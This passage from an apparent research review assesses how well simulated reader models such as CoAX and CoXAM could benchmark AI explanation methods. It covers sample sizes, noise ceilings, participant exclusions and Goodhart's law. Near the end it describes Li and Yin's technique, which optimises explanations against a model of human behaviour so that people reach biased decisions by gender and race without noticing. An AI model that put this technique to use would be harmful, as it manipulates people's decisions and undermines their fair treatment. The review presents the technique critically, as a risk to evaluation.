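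## What validation against human data requires

CoXAM's negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures its fit to the same answers used to set its parameters, which is an easier test than Centaur would face. A paper could report either result as agreement with people, so it matters what the researchers withheld from a model before comparing it with human data. The table lists six kinds of evidence, with the strongest last.

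| Evidence | Human data compared with the model | Reader models that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The answers that set its parameters | Bayesian saliency model, CoAX, CoXAM |
| New trials | Other answers from the same people | Bayesian saliency model |
| New people | Answers from people who played no part in the fitting | Language models, in one replayed experiment |
| New datasets | Answers about loans, say, after fitting on wines | Language models, in the same experiment |
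| New explanation methods | Answers with a method absent from the fitting | Language models, in the same experiment |
| Preserved ranking | The order of several such methods | None for more than two methods |

Predicting new trials is much harder than fitting old ones. Suppose a person answers 18 trials by tossing a coin, and a researcher then picks whichever of four unrelated strategies best matches her answers. Each strategy will match about 9 answers, but the best of the four will match about 11 on average, or 62 per cent. On the next 18 trials, the chosen strategy will match only about 9. CoAX chooses among strategies in the same way using blocks of 18 answers, so some of its fit may come from chance.

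The Bayesian saliency model passed a test on new trials when Yang and colleagues left out one image at a time. Its priors and drawings came from other groups, so only its one parameter depended on the people whose answers it predicted. To test the model on new people, the researchers would only need to keep that parameter fixed and recruit a second group.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues could have tested CoAX on new trials without extra participants by using the parameters fitted to each person's first session to predict their answers in the second. Instead, they fitted each session separately and compared the two only on the share of participants best fitted by random answering, which was 14.3 per cent in one and 14.0 per cent in the other. The share was stable, but it may have included different people in each session. A test on new datasets would also take little extra work, because the virtual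 participants already use one set of parameter distributions for all three datasets. The team could estimate those distributions from the wine and forest datasets and then simulate the income task.

CoXAM can be tested across tasks because its retrieval threshold and its penalty per second of thought apply to both forward and counterfactual simulation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues could have used the values fitted to a person's 40 forward answers to predict her 40 edits, but they fitted the parameters again for the edits. Busemeyer and Wang (2000) recommend the stricter procedure, which they call the generalisation criterion. Researchers estimate the parameters in one experimental design, freeze them, and compare models by their predictions for a different design. Flexibility then gives a model little advantage, because a parameter fitted to chance patterns in the first design will usually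 make predictions worse in the second.

The language models used to replay Celar and Byrne's experiment were not fitted to its participants' data, so the replay tested them on new people, subject matter and explanations, unless the published paper was in their training data. But the experiment compared only two types of explanation, and there are no human results to check ConSim's much longer rankings against.

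The best evidence on rankings comes from the trained agents of Chen and colleagues and the simulations of Nofshin and colleagues, which include very little psychology. Both showed differences between explanations that also appeared among people. CoAX and CoXAM have not been tested in a comparable way, so we don't know whether their simulated memory and strategies would improve on those results.

### What a good fit leaves out

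Psychologists have argued for decades about how much a close fit to data should count as evidence for a theory. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), hold that a close fit alone is not enough reason to believe a theory with free parameters. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory.

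In the forest data from the CoAX study, people scored 94.7 per cent with signed bars in view and between 56.6 and 61.7 per cent in the other four conditions. CoAX's accuracy correlates with theirs at .994 across the five conditions. A program that predicted one high score for signed bars in view and the same lower score for every other condition would correlate at .993. Nearly all of the agreement therefore comes from people scoring higher with signed bars in view, which was never in doubt because the bars give away the answer. People's scores in the other four conditions did not differ significantly, so the human results could not rule out any of the 24 possible orders of those four.

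*Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepts that a good fit can be persuasive, as in Kepler's case. His theory clearly excluded certain observations, so the data might plausibly have contradicted it. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, likewise asks for tests that a theory could fail. The prior predictive is the range of results a model predicts before fitting, and the data prior is the range researchers consider plausible in advance. A test is strong if the model allows only a small part of the plausible range.

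Finding out which rankings of explanation methods CoAX can produce would take only computing time. The fitting procedure searched retrieval thresholds from −2.8 to −1.5, one to four attended features, and values of $\zeta$, the response to the total score, from 0.1 to 5. One could run the simulated reader across these ranges with different mixtures of strategies and list every ranking that results. If importance bars can rank above or below no explanation depending on the settings, then matching the human order of that pair is weak evidence for the model. If one method ranks first under all settings, that result is a real prediction.

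Fitted parameters also need a check that requires no participants. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends simulating answers with known parameter values and seeing whether the fitting procedure recovers those values. Researchers can check whole models the same way, by simulating readers who use each strategy and counting how often the procedure identifies the right strategy.

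The fitting procedure may often pick the wrong strategy when a reader gives few answers. Suppose two strategies give the same answer on 16 of 18 cases, and a reader follows her own strategy 75 per cent of the time. Only the other two cases can distinguish the strategies. She has a 6 per cent chance of going against her strategy on both, which makes the wrong strategy fit better, and a 38 per cent chance of going against it on just one, which makes the two fit equally well. If the procedure breaks ties at random, it will mislabel a quarter of such readers. The CoAX paper reports how many people used each strategy but gives no results on whether its procedure can recover known strategies, so its shares could be off by a similar amount.

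CoXAM's retrieval threshold may be hard to recover from the counterfactual task. Changing the threshold had only a modest effect on how often simulated edits succeeded, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that memory limits did not affect performance on this task. A person's edits may therefore contain little information about their memory, and many threshold values would fit those edits about equally well.

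### Correlation and order

A model can pass all these checks and still rank methods badly. Here are invented accuracies for six explanation methods:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, % correct | 60 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 73 | 74 |
| Model, % correct | 61 | 65 | 68 | 74 | 73 | 71 |

The correlation is .95 and the typical error is 1.6 percentage points, slightly better than the 1.8 points that CoXAM achieved on the forward task. But the model reverses the order of the top three, so a developer who trusts it will choose D, although people do best with F.

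Counting pairs is more informative. Six methods make 15 pairs, and the model gets three of them wrong, an error rate of 20 per cent. All three mistakes concern differences of one or two points, which may not matter to the developer. If she ignores differences below a margin of $m$ points, the measure becomes

$$\text{pairwise error rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order, among those that count}}{\text{pairs that differ by at least } m \text{ points among people}}.$$

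With $m = 3$, twelve pairs remain and the model predicts all of them correctly. The same predictions can therefore be used to discard the worst methods, but not to choose between the best. Choosing D instead of F lowers accuracy by two points, and a benchmark should report that loss too.

In the published CoAX results, the five conditions make ten pairs on each of three datasets, and CoAX orders 29 of the 30 pairs as people did. However, people's scores differed significantly in only 13 of the pairs, and in ten of those the better condition was signed bars in view. Only the remaining three test anything less obvious, and CoAX ordered them correctly after its parameters had been fitted to the same people.

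### How many people a ranking needs

A model's ranking can't be more certain than the human ranking that it has to match. Suppose two methods differ by $d$ points, separate groups use them, and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of $s$ points. The number of people needed per method is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which means that a study of this size will detect a real difference of $d$ points four times out of five. With $s = 10$ and $d = 3$, the study needs about 175 people per method.

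Existing studies are much smaller. In the CoXAM study, about 57 people used each format on each dataset, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 5 points if the standard deviation is 10. In the CoAX study, about 16 people per dataset had no explanation and 32 had signed attributions, so with the same standard deviation, a difference between the two groups would have to reach 8 or 9 points to be detected.

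The number of participants needed grows faster than the number of methods compared. Ten methods at 175 people each would need 1,750 people, but comparing every pair of methods takes 45 tests, and with that many, some differences will look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by 45, which raises the requirement to about 374 people per method, or 3,740 in all. At £7 each, the amount CoXAM's participants received, paying them would cost about £26,000 for one task and one dataset.

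There are two ways to economise:

- *More trials per person.* If people are right 70 per cent of the time, luck alone gives scores over 40 trials a standard deviation of 7.2 points. That is about half of the variance in the example. With 160 trials, about 106 people per method would be enough, provided they didn't tire.
- *The same people for both methods.* If a person's two scores correlate at .5, about 87 people in total can replace the 350. But reading one explanation teaches people about the AI before they see the other, and the CoAX study gave each person only one type for that reason.

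Even in a large study with 175 people per method, two methods that truly differ by one point will come out in the wrong order about 17 per cent of the time. A perfect reader model would then appear to be wrong. This is another reason to set a margin and exclude pairs of methods whose difference falls below it.

### Who took part and who named the strategies

A large sample doesn't help if it leaves out the readers who struggle. Both main studies by Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension test, and the CoXAM study excluded nearly half its participants. Some screening is reasonable, since a person who has misread the instructions tells us little about explanations. In the CoAX study, however, the test questions depended on the explanation format. People with signed attributions had to find the two features that counted towards Type 2, and people with importance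 bars the two most important features. Failing such a question is evidence that the format is hard to read.

Excluding people who fail the test could reverse a ranking. In an invented example, half of the people who see format A pass, and they score an average of 80 per cent. With format B, 90 per cent pass and average 75 per cent. Among those who passed, A is ahead by five points. If everyone who failed would have scored 50 per cent, the averages for all readers would be 65 per cent for A and 72.5 per cent for B. The CoAX paper gives the total number of exclusions but not the number for each display, so nobody can make this calculation with real figures.

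Minimum completion times can have a similar effect. In the saliency-map experiment, Yang and colleagues removed anyone who finished in less than five minutes with maps or three minutes without. They set both limits in advance to exclude people who weren't paying attention. But someone who finishes quickly may be ignoring the maps, as some real users will.

The strategies come from even fewer people. CoAX's came from 20 students, each of whom used two of the three displays, so about 13 students on average used each display. If 10 per cent of all readers use a strategy, there is a 25 per cent chance that none of 13 students will show it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe their four strategies as an initial, partial set. They mention a plausible fifth, in which people recall earlier cases with similar attribution scores, and suggest that it might appear among experts or people with more practice.

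The fitting procedure can't detect strategies that the model leaves out. It will assign a reader who uses one to the most similar strategy in the model, or to random answering. Some of the 14.2 per cent of readers whom the CoAX study classed as random may have been using such a strategy.

The researchers also influence what they find. For both models, two members of the team sorted the students' comments into strategies and the senior member reviewed their work. The same team then built the model and chose the programs to compare it with. In the CoXAM interviews, the experimenters partly guided the students, which may have encouraged some ways of reading the tree or the table. The CoAX team left the numbers off the attribution bars to avoid overloading people. With the numbers shown, students might have added them up exactly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have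 favoured some strategies and suppressed others.

They also argue that strategies should come from studies of the people who will use the explanations, because developers may not think like users. For a bank, that means interviewing loan officers. It would help if a second team that hasn't seen the model sorted the same comments independently. If the two teams produce different lists, the strategies partly reflect who did the sorting.

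### A matched test with simulated participants

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied people's preferences between chatbots and gave each participant a simulated twin that repeated the same experiment. This design provides a pattern for comparing simulated people with real ones, although the experiment provides no direct evidence about explanations.

The 530 participants came from 52 countries and had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each now talked to four language models without knowing which was which, and ranked them after each of four topics. The first model was an ordinary Llama. The second had extra training on everyone's earlier ratings, and the third had similar training that also adapted it to the individual participant. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

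GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographic details, values and stated wishes for AI. In one version it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other it held its own conversations first. Kirk and colleagues compared 1,855 human rankings with their simulated counterparts:

| Measure | GPT-4o with the human conversations | GPT-4o with its own conversations | People's own consistency |
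|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the models' overall scores | .99 | .98 | not applicable |
| Agreement on individual rankings (Kendall's $\tau$) | .22 | .11 | .57 |
| Favourite identified, % (25% by chance) | 40.1 | 32.3 | 68.8 |

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. A value of .22 means the simulated participant agreed with the real one on about 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The overall scores could still match almost perfectly, because a slight tendency in the right direction adds up over 1,855 rankings.

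The last column is a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could do given that people are inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues estimated it by checking how well each participant's ratings of the conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100, agreed with the same person's ranking. Without this figure, a reader might compare .22 with a perfect score of 1, which even the participants did not reach.

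A study of explanations could estimate the ceiling on model performance by showing participants some cases twice. If a person gives her usual answer 90 per cent of the time, her two answers will agree on 82 per cent of repeated cases. On new trials, no model could then be expected to predict more than 90 per cent of her answers or achieve an average NLL below 0.33 per trial. CoAX reports a fitted NLL of 0.31 with signed attributions but no ceiling, so this figure could be close to the limit or far from it, depending on how consistent its participants were.

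PRISM-X also shows how a very high correlation can hide a ranking error. People slightly preferred the individually adapted model to the one trained on pooled ratings. GPT-4o reversed this order when it read the human conversations, despite the correlation of .99, but ranked the two correctly when it held its own conversations. The error is small because people preferred the adapted model by only 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, and the two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. If the comparison had counted only pairs that people rated at least three points apart, it would have excluded this one.

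The simulated participants had other faults that did not show in the overall scores. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9 per cent of the time and the one in the last position 7.2 per cent of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1 and 28.6 per cent. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the positions, so this bias mostly cancelled out, but it could have decided the winner in a benchmark that always presented SHAP before LIME. The simulated conversations were also much more alike than the human ones. If simulated scores are also too uniform, small differences between methods will look more certain than they are.

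Kirk and colleagues call their simulation approach widely used but relatively naive, and more elaborate simulated users may do better. Their study design would work for CoAX or CoXAM as well as for a language model, because it requires only that people and programs do the same tasks with the same materials.

### A validation protocol

Researchers could test a reader model as a benchmark for explanation methods as follows. The numbers are based on an assumed margin of three points and an assumed standard deviation of ten.

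1. *Withhold methods, data and people.* The researchers fit the model to some explanation methods on some datasets and then freeze every setting. They reserve six other methods and two other datasets for the test, and recruit people who took no part in the fitting. Six methods make 15 pairs on each dataset, or 30 in all.

2. *Register the predictions.* Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish the code, the settings and the predicted accuracy for each of the 12 combinations of method and dataset. They also fix the margin, the screening rule and the analysis. Yang and colleagues' registration left the free parameter open, but here the numbers themselves are on record, so nobody can adjust them afterwards.

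3. *Register simple baselines as well.* One baseline scores each method by how often its explanation points to the AI's answer. Another counts the items that a person has to read, and a third is a trained agent of the kind that Chen and colleagues used. A language-model reader also needs a fake explanation that only reveals the labels. If a baseline orders the pairs as accurately as the cognitive model, the simulated memory and strategies have added nothing to the ranking.

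4. *Run the human study at full size.* With 175 people for each combination, the study needs 2,100 people, or £14,700 in fees at CoXAM's rate. The researchers assign people to methods at random before the comprehension test and let those who fail it continue. They then report results with and without them, and the failure rate for each method. Everyone sees a few cases twice, which gives the noise ceiling.

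5. *Report the pairwise error rate.* The researchers give the rate for all pairs that differ by at least three points among people, beside the rates for the baselines. They also split the participants into two random halves and report how often one half puts those pairs in a different order from the other. A table of the pairs that the model got wrong shows whether the errors concern one dataset or one kind of explanation, and a separate figure gives the accuracy lost by choosing the model's favourite.

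6. *State the uncertainty of the error rate.* Three errors in 30 pairs give a rate of 10 per cent, but the true rate could lie anywhere between about 3 and 26 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater still, because the same method appears in several pairs and one badly predicted method can cause several errors. The researchers can narrow the range by adding datasets, at a cost of 1,050 people for each one that includes all six methods.

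## What a validated comprehension score would leave out

Even if a reader model passed this test and ranked explanation methods by comprehension almost exactly as people's results do, two premises of the benchmark claim could still be false. People who correctly predict an AI's behavior might not understand the AI, and the methods that help them predict its behavior might not be the ones that help them in practice.

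### Right predictions from the wrong rule

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people on a task where they could not rely on common sense. Each item was a wavy line with a heatmap over it. A simulated AI put the line in Class A if one short stretch contained a peak and in Class B if it contained a valley. The stretch could be anywhere, and the rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look. They did 20 practice trials, learning the AI's answer each time, then 20 test trials without feedback.

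The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They varied how much of the highlighted area covered the right stretch, and each participant saw only one level:

| Overlap with the right stretch, % | People | Forward accuracy, % | People who named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 69.0 | 14 |
| 85 | 51 | 62.5 | 17 |
| 70 | 50 | 54.4 | 4 |
| 55 | 48 | 52.5 | 2 |

With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right. Someone guessing would do that only about once in 170 attempts, so luck can't explain the result. But when the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, and two reported no pattern.

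This is weaker evidence than it seems against treating prediction as proof of understanding. Baer and colleagues point out that an abstract pattern is hard to put into words and that short written answers are hard to classify. Some of these people may have used the rule without being able to state it, as native speakers can with grammar. Also, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule predicted well, a much larger share than the share of good predictors who named the rule.

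How much this matters depends on what the person has to do next. A habit that gives the right answers is enough for someone who only has to predict the AI on familiar kinds of cases, but an auditor who has to report what the AI responds to needs to know the rule itself. A benchmark could partly distinguish the habit from the rule by including test items on which the likely wrong rules give wrong answers. For example, someone who judges by the overall trend would fail on a falling line with a peak in the highlighted stretch.

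### A separate score for faithfulness

The same experiment tests the common assumption among developers that more faithful explanations are easier to understand. Accuracy fell significantly when the overlap dropped from 100 to 70 per cent. It fell by 6.6 points between 100 and 85 per cent, but that result was inconclusive, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not differ significantly between 70 and 55 per cent, and the data rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

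Two methods with overlaps of 70 and 55 per cent would therefore look about equally good on a comprehension benchmark, although the second misses nearly half of what the AI used. A faithfulness score cannot replace the comprehension score either. More than half of the people with perfect heatmaps got fewer than 16 items right, and many were close to chance. Six of them described only the highlighted areas and not the line underneath, so the format may have caused their difficulty.

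Forward accuracy partly measures faithfulness, because the right answer is always the AI's own. It reveals gross errors, as the fall from 69.0 to 54.4 per cent shows, but misses explanations that give away the answer without describing how the AI reached it, like the fake saliency maps and fake concepts discussed earlier. Those would score very well on comprehension and very badly on faithfulness, so a benchmark needs to report both. It could also exclude any method below a minimum level of faithfulness and rank the rest by comprehension.

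But the faithfulness score would be less reliable than the one in this experiment. Baer and colleagues knew the right stretch because they had built the data and the AI's answers themselves. For a real AI, researchers usually hide or alter the features that an explanation marks as important and see how much the AI's output changes. Baer and colleagues note that the results depend on how researchers alter the features, and that different measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation.

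### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave people with false beliefs. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK explanations of programs that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The programs were small decision trees and linear models, which are simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate. Each participant saw four kinds:

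- *Decision surface*: a chart of how the prediction for one patient changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed.
- *Feature importance*: a bar chart of how much the program relies on each feature overall.
- *Counterfactual*: a sentence giving a small change that would have led to a low-risk prediction.
- *Model architecture*: the tree itself, or the equation with its table of factors.

For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them. For example, an importance chart doesn't show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk, because its bars have no direction. In the last column below, the figure for counterfactuals comes from the paper, and the other three are estimates calculated from its regression coefficients.

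| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the statement, % | Correct when it did not, % |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85 | about 24 |
| Feature importance | 68 | about 20 |
| Counterfactual | 53 | 39 |
| Model architecture | 50 | about 27 |

The data only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. People did over-read counterfactuals less than the other three explanations. But the model architecture was the hardest to understand, and people seem to have over-read it about as often as the two easy charts, neither of which differed significantly from it in the main regression.

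The low scores in the last column may have causes other than over-reading. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for only 1.9 of eight statements. By the same estimates, about 1.1 of those choices were correct and 0.8 were not, which suggests that people were reluctant to give that answer. Some may also have answered from general knowledge, since many people know that being overweight raises the risk of diabetes. Each format also had its own statements, and some may have been harder than others.

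The result still matters for a benchmark, because the choice of question changes which explanation type scores higher. Feature importance scores 15 points higher than counterfactuals on questions about what the explanations contain, but about 19 points lower on questions about what they leave out. People's confidence wouldn't reveal the problem either, because with feature importance and model architecture, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't draw one.

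Simulation tasks can reveal over-reading when it affects a prediction, as it did when Chen and colleagues' pilot participants misread the furniture scores. A benchmark with several kinds of task would therefore catch some over-reading. Forward simulation alone might miss it, because someone can add up the bars correctly and still believe something false about what would happen if a feature changed.

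Adding "cannot tell" as an answer would make the test more direct, but CoAX and CoXAM have no way to give it. They could treat a probability close to 0.5 as "cannot tell", but that would represent doubt between two labels rather than recognition that the explanation doesn't address the question. A CoAX reader with importance bars does roughly the opposite, filling in the missing directions from memory and using them as if the display had supplied them.

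### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

In most real uses, the AI's answer is on the screen. A loan officer, for example, needs to judge whether that answer is right. Forward simulation tests only whether she can predict the answer, which she doesn't need to do when she can see it.

Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and officers must accept or reject each of its answers. Two explanation methods give these invented results:

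| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward accuracy, % | 90 | 80 |
| Correct AI answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected, out of 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 84 |

A comprehension benchmark would rank A above B. But officers who use A do no better than if they had accepted every answer, while B helps them catch most of the mistakes.

Real methods may not behave like this, but researchers have long had reason to worry that they do. Baer and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that success on a stand-in task such as forward simulation doesn't necessarily carry over to how well a person and an AI perform together. The evidence they review on decisions is mixed. In several studies, explanations made people rely on an AI more whether or not it was right. In others, explanations reduced excessive reliance and improved decisions. In the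 CoAX paper, Bin Rawshan and colleagues mention a series of large experiments in which explanations could make it harder for people to notice the AI's mistakes.

Wrong explanations can also do lasting damage. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment on recognising architectural styles in which incorrect explanations lowered the joint performance of people and AI, and the participants also did worse when they later worked alone. A test of how well people predict the AI would not have measured that loss.

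Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimal requirement. They argue that if an explanation can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is a good reason to reject methods that fail when users need a general picture of the AI, but it is less convincing when an explanation only has to expose a single error. If an explanation shows that a refusal rests on an income of 4,000 instead of 40,000, the officer can spot the typing mistake and overrule the AI, even if she couldn't predict its answer for the next applicant.

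Success on the task also doesn't show whether people should follow the AI. In Baer and colleagues' experiment the AI was always right, so a correct explanation described both the AI and the task correctly. A real AI may have learned a bad rule, such as recognising a fish by the angler's hands. A faithful explanation would then help people predict the AI's answers, but they would also have to notice that the rule is bad. Baer and colleagues propose a study that separately varies whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct.

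The CoAX and CoXAM papers acknowledge this gap and suggest ways to close it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that to simulate joint decisions, CoXAM would need one mental model of the AI's answer, another of the correct answer, and a measure of trust. The CoAX paper adds that people may change their reasoning strategies when the task changes. Someone who adds up bars to predict an AI's answer might only check whether the longest bar looks sensible when the answer is already shown. Settings fitted to the prediction task would then no longer describe how people read the explanation, so a decision benchmark would need its own human data.

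### One score for different readers

An average score can be far from most individual readers' scores. With fully correct heatmaps, the participants in Baer and colleagues' study averaged 69 per cent, but they fell into two groups, one near chance and one well above it. If the 28 lower scorers averaged 50 per cent, the 23 higher scorers must have averaged about 92, so the overall mean describes neither group. Another explanation method could reach the same mean by helping everyone a little. A company that trains a few specialists might prefer the heatmaps, while someone running a public website might prefer the other method.

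Some of these differences are related to people's backgrounds. Xuan and colleagues found that people with more education understood more of what an explanation contained and were better at recognising what it left out. Those with a background in science or technology got an average of 2.74 of the four answerable statements right, compared with 2.46 for the rest. Baer and colleagues describe a bird identification experiment in which incorrect explanations harmed non-experts most, presumably because experts could see when an explanation didn't fit the bird. Faithfulness may therefore matter more when ranking explanation methods for lay people than for experts.

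Other differences are hard to guess. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people who were better at reading graphs did slightly worse on the answerable statements, with a correlation of −0.20. Few designers of a simulated reader would have built in this pattern.

A comprehension score can entirely miss the difficulties of readers with impaired vision. In Labarta and colleagues' heatmap study, these readers were about as accurate as other people but reported more effort. CoAX and CoXAM couldn't simulate this difference in effort, because both receive the content of the display as data, with no visual step. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest adding a stage for visual perception, with settings for legibility and noise. That might work for someone who sees the bars less clearly, but it wouldn't be enough for someone who hears the scores one after another through screen-reading software, because that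 person has to remember the first score while listening to the fifth.

Evaluators could build a separate reader model for each group. In the CoAX paper, Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that their model underrepresents the strategies of marginalised groups, but that the same procedure could add those groups' strategies and settings. Each group would need its own interviews, fitting and validation. At the size proposed earlier, the validation studies alone would take 2,100 people per group, or 6,300 for three groups, and it would be hard to find that many loan officers or people with a particular visual impairment.

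Once the models exist, someone still has to decide how to use their scores. Take two methods with these invented results:

| | Lay readers, % | Experts, % | Readers with impaired vision, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 75 | 90 | 55 | 73.3 |
| Method B | 70 | 82 | 68 | 73.3 |

A and B have the same average score, but a hospital choosing a tool for specialists would probably want A, while a tax office that has to serve everyone should prefer B. Weighting each group by its size would favour A wherever few readers have impaired vision. A reader model can't determine the right weighting, so the benchmark should publish a score for each group and leave the weighting to whoever is accountable for it.

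### Training explanations on a simulated reader

So far, the explanation methods have stayed the same while the benchmark measured them. Once a score affects sales or approval, developers will adjust their methods to raise it, and by Goodhart's law the score will become a less reliable measure. In both papers, Bin Rawshan and colleagues apply the law to goals their models leave out, such as users' trust and satisfaction.

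Errors in the reader model can also raise the score. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of an explanation that are all equally good for people, and the model's scores are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of three points. The best-scoring version will be about 7.5 points above the average, entirely because of error. This false lead grows as she tries more versions. Validation on a few existing methods wouldn't reveal the problem, because nobody designed those methods to score well on the model.

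Bin Rawshan and colleagues nevertheless suggest in both papers that developers could optimise explanations against their models. The developer would have the simulated reader answer questions about many explanations and train a neural network to predict its answers. The developer could then use the network to calculate how a small change in an explanation would affect the simulated answer, and adjust the explanation method step by step. But the network only approximates the simulated reader, which itself only approximates people, and the optimisation can exploit the errors of both.

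They cite *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) for this proposal. Li and Yin used a model of human behaviour to change people's decisions. In their experiments, people saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation and then made the final decision. The four tasks were judging whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, judging whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting bias in short texts, and detecting toxic language in short texts.

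Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people and, for each task, trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the facts of the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation's score for each feature. On data held back from training, the networks were right 65 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the task. These figures are not especially impressive on their own, since a program that assumes people always follow the AI would be right every time they did.

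The researchers then chose the decision they wanted a person to make, started from random feature scores, and adjusted the scores until the network predicted that decision. They needed no access to the AI, so the finished scores contained no information about how it had reached its recommendation. A penalty was supposed to keep the sum of the scores on the side of the recommendation. As printed, the penalty is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the scores, and some of the finished explanations may have contradicted the AI.

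In the hostile version, the target on the income task was "over 50,000" for men and "not over 50,000" for women. On the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for black defendants and "will not" for white ones. New participants saw either these explanations or ordinary ones from SHAP or LIME, alongside the same AI predictions. Li and Yin report that the altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair. In a well-meant version, altered explanations significantly improved decisions in most of the tasks. People generally noticed nothing wrong with them.

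A comprehension benchmark might not notice either. Here are invented scores for a woman whom the AI rates as earning more than 50,000 dollars:

| Feature | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Education | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Working hours | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Occupation | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Age | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total | +0.4 | +0.4 |

A CoAX reader that adds up signed scores gets the same total from both columns, so it assigns the AI's answer the same probability, 0.75. The altered explanation might make a real person doubt the recommendation, but its comprehension score is as good as the original's. A faithfulness check could catch the difference, because changing the working hours wouldn't change the AI's output much.

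In the CoXAM paper, Bin Rawshan and colleagues distinguish their aim from this kind of use. They want people to actually understand an AI better, not just feel that they do, and they hope that a model of faulty reasoning will help designers prevent it. The purposes do differ, but the only technical difference is the choice of target. The same procedure that adjusts an explanation until a simulated reader predicts the AI correctly can adjust it until the reader makes whatever decision a lender or an employer would like. Li and Yin's results suggest that the model of the reader doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work.

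### Hypotheses, benchmarks and regulation

Bin Rawshan and colleagues intend both models only for forming hypotheses, which user studies must then confirm. But the CoXAM paper also presents its model as a way to speed up benchmarking, and the CoAX paper ends with the hope that easier testing will provide a basis for benchmarks that support compliance with new AI regulation.

The first two positions are compatible if a benchmark is a tool for developers, who use simulated scores only to choose which explanations go into a user study. The study will reveal a bad choice before customers see it. This is still hypothesis testing, because the study tests the ranking that the scores produce.

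Regulation is harder to reconcile with that position. Xuan and colleagues describe European data protection law as entitling people to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in automated decisions, though it remains unclear what counts as meaningful. A certificate of compliance would be a conclusive claim that people can understand an explanation, and by Bin Rawshan and colleagues' own standard such a claim needs evidence from people. Goodhart's law would also be the greatest concern in compliance, because a company that can run the reader model has a strong incentive to train its explanations to score well on it.

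A regulator could still use simulated scores to decide which explanations need a human study. It could require one for every explanation that scores badly and for a random sample of those that score well. Suppose explanations from 30 lenders pass the simulated test, but 10 of them confuse people. If the regulator picks five of the 30 at random for a human study, it has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the confusing ones.
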